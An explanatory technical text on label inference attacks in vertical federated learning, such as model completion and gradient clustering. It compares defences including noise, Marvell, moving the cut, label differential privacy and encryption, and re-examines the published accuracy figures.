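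To test the explanation, the researchers kept the pictures and changed the labels. For example, the network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They report that the accuracy of model completion on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, but most of that drop comes from how they adjusted for guessing. They divided the attack's accuracy by the new guessing rate (50%) and multiplied it by the old one (10%). A perfect attack on odd and even digits would then score only 20%. The reported 18.7% corresponds to an unadjusted accuracy of about 93%, so the attack worked almost as well as before.

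The same adjustment affects CIFAR-10. When the researchers merged its ten classes into five, the reported accuracy fell from 29.6% to 23.5%, but 23.5% corresponds to an unadjusted accuracy of 47% on a task where guessing would score 20%. Some other results do support the explanation. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the accuracy of clustering hidden states fell from 20.5% to 9.6% on the most altered task. Guessing always scores 10% on this dataset after the adjustment, so the attack did no better than guessing. The match between labels and natural groups therefore matters for some attacks, but the tests do not show that the success of label inference is generally illusory.

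### Moving the cut

If the attacker's later layers reveal the most about the labels, the parties can defend against the attack by moving the cut closer to the input, which gives those layers to the label holder. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this defence on the original labels. The table shows the attack's accuracy before and after they moved the cut by three layers.

| Dataset | Model completion | Clustering of hidden states |
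|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% → 93.9% | 94.7% → 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% → 29.2% | 37.9% → 18.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.8% → 26.5% | 44.3% → 13.8% |
| SVHN | 83.9% → 64.5% | 73.0% → 20.5% |
| German traffic signs | 79.8% → 64.7% | 55.5% → 36.3% |

The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, and on some datasets it improved by about one point. But the researchers' claim that the defence reduces attacks to guessing is only roughly true, and only for the clustering attack on CINIC-10. On MNIST the defence barely helps. The label holder also has to run more layers, and the other party's inputs become easier to reconstruct because fewer layers have processed them. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore advise against moving the cut as far as possible towards the input.

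It is unclear how well this defence works against gradient clustering. Liu and Lyu recovered 74.5% of CIFAR-10 labels even with the cut after the first layer. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that a gradient-clustering attack performed very poorly in their tests, sometimes worse than guessing, even on MNIST. They do not explain the difference, so a label holder should not rely on the more reassuring result.

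### Hiding labels in the gradients

Li and colleagues designed Marvell, a noise-based defence for two classes. Ordinary Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, although the gradients of buyers and non-buyers differ mainly along one line. Marvell adds more noise along that line and uses different amounts for the two classes. For a fixed total amount of noise, it looks for the mixture that makes the two distributions $P_1$ and $P_0$ most alike. If

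$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1) \le \epsilon < 4,$$

no method of scoring single gradients can have a leak AUC above $\frac12 + \frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{2} - \frac{\epsilon}{8}$. For $\epsilon = 0.04$, the limit is 0.595, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. To choose the noise, Marvell assumes that the original gradients follow bell curves, which is only an approximation.

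On a set of skin-cancer images, Marvell's strongest setting lowered the leak AUC from about 1 to about 0.5. With heavy ordinary noise, the leak AUC for the direction attack was still above 0.9. At the same loss of utility, Marvell almost always leaked less than ordinary noise.

The limit applies to one gradient at a time, but the platform receives a new gradient for the same user in every pass through the data. If the underlying gradient changed little between passes, the platform could average away much of the noise, as with repeated noisy copies of an embedding. Li and colleagues leave this attack as an open question.

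Gradient compression, which sets a gradient's smallest entries to zero, offers little protection. Liu and Lyu's clustering attack remained accurate even when they removed up to 90% of the entries. When they trained the label holder's layers with differential privacy, the attack failed only at settings that also ruined the joint model. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether a record was used in training, but here both parties already know that.

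Label differential privacy instead randomises the labels before training. With $K$ classes, the holder keeps each true label with probability

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon + K - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 1$, it keeps 73% of the labels. If the holder does this once and trains only on the results, the guarantee covers every gradient and every trained layer. But if 100 of 10,000 users are buyers, about 73 of them keep their label, while some 2,660 non-buyers also appear as buyers. Fewer than 3% of the apparent buyers actually bought anything, which protects them well but makes training much harder. The guarantee also does not stop the platform from predicting purchases from viewing habits, since that is the purpose of the joint model.

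Other defences change what the network learns to predict. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) introduced the confusional autoencoder, which turns each label into a set of misleading probabilities that only the label holder can convert back. Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which the holder secretly swaps the names of the classes. This stops their own attack if the classes are similar in size and the attacker knows no labels. A few known labels, or one class that is much larger than the others, can reveal the swap. The autoencoder may have the same weakness if it always gives a class the same probabilities, because the records would still group by class.

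The table compares defences that have figures for both the attack and the joint model. "Noise and pruning" adds noise to selected gradient entries and sets the rest to zero.

| Defence | Dataset and attack | Attack's accuracy | Joint model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | MNIST, ExPLoit | Falls by 77% | Falls by 4% |
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, ExPLoit | Falls by 79% | Falls by 38% |
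| Laplace noise, scale 0.001 | CIFAR-10, gradient signs | 100% → 49.1% | 83.2% with the defence |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.01 | CIFAR-10, gradient signs | 100% → 24.5% | 71.9% with the defence |
| Compression, second-strongest setting | CIFAR-10, gradient signs | 100% → 92.5% | 80.5% with the defence |
| Noise and pruning | CIFAR-10, gradient signs | 100% → 38.9% | 82.2% with the defence |
| Noise and pruning | CIFAR-10, active model completion | 84.8% → about 25% | 81.4% → about 40% |
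| Rounded gradients | CIFAR-10, active model completion | 84.8% → about 25% | 81.4% → about 60% |
| Cut moved by three layers | CIFAR-10, model completion | 43.2% → 29.2% | 60.5% → 60.8% |

Adding noise to gradients and pruning them works well against an attacker who only reads the gradients' signs, but using this defence to stop model completion halves the joint model's accuracy. Model completion depends on how well the attacker's layers have trained, so degrading the gradients enough to stop it also degrades the joint model. Moving the cut between the parties' layers avoids this trade-off, but much of the label information still leaks. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe label differential privacy but do not test it against these attacks.

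### What encryption leaves behind

Homomorphic encryption can hide the vectors that pass between the parties, but the platform usually still needs a gradient, averaged over a batch of users, to update the weights in its own layers. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* reports that an attacker can recover labels from these averages with high accuracy even when the exchange is encrypted.

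A simple case shows how. Suppose the platform's part of the model multiplies each feature by one weight and adds the results to the logit. For $m$ users with features $x_i$, the average gradient is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

If two users have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), both predictions are 0.01, and only the first user bought something, the average is (−0.495, 0.005). The platform knows the features, so it can tell from the negative first entry that the first user is the buyer. In larger batches, the platform can solve for the labels in the same way if it has at least as many independent equations as users.

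Model completion doesn't even need the averages. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) classifies it as an attack on a finished model, which requires no access to gradients or other exchanged values. If encryption leaves the calculations unchanged, the platform gets the same trained layers as it would without encryption, so it can start the attack from the same point.

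To remove that starting point, the parties would have to keep the platform's trained weights encrypted too, or split them into shares that neither party can use alone. They would have to cooperate on every later prediction, with all the computation that encrypted search and multiparty computation require. The platform could still train its own network on its features and any labels it knows, but it would have to start with untrained layers, which made the attack far less accurate in Fu and colleagues' tests.
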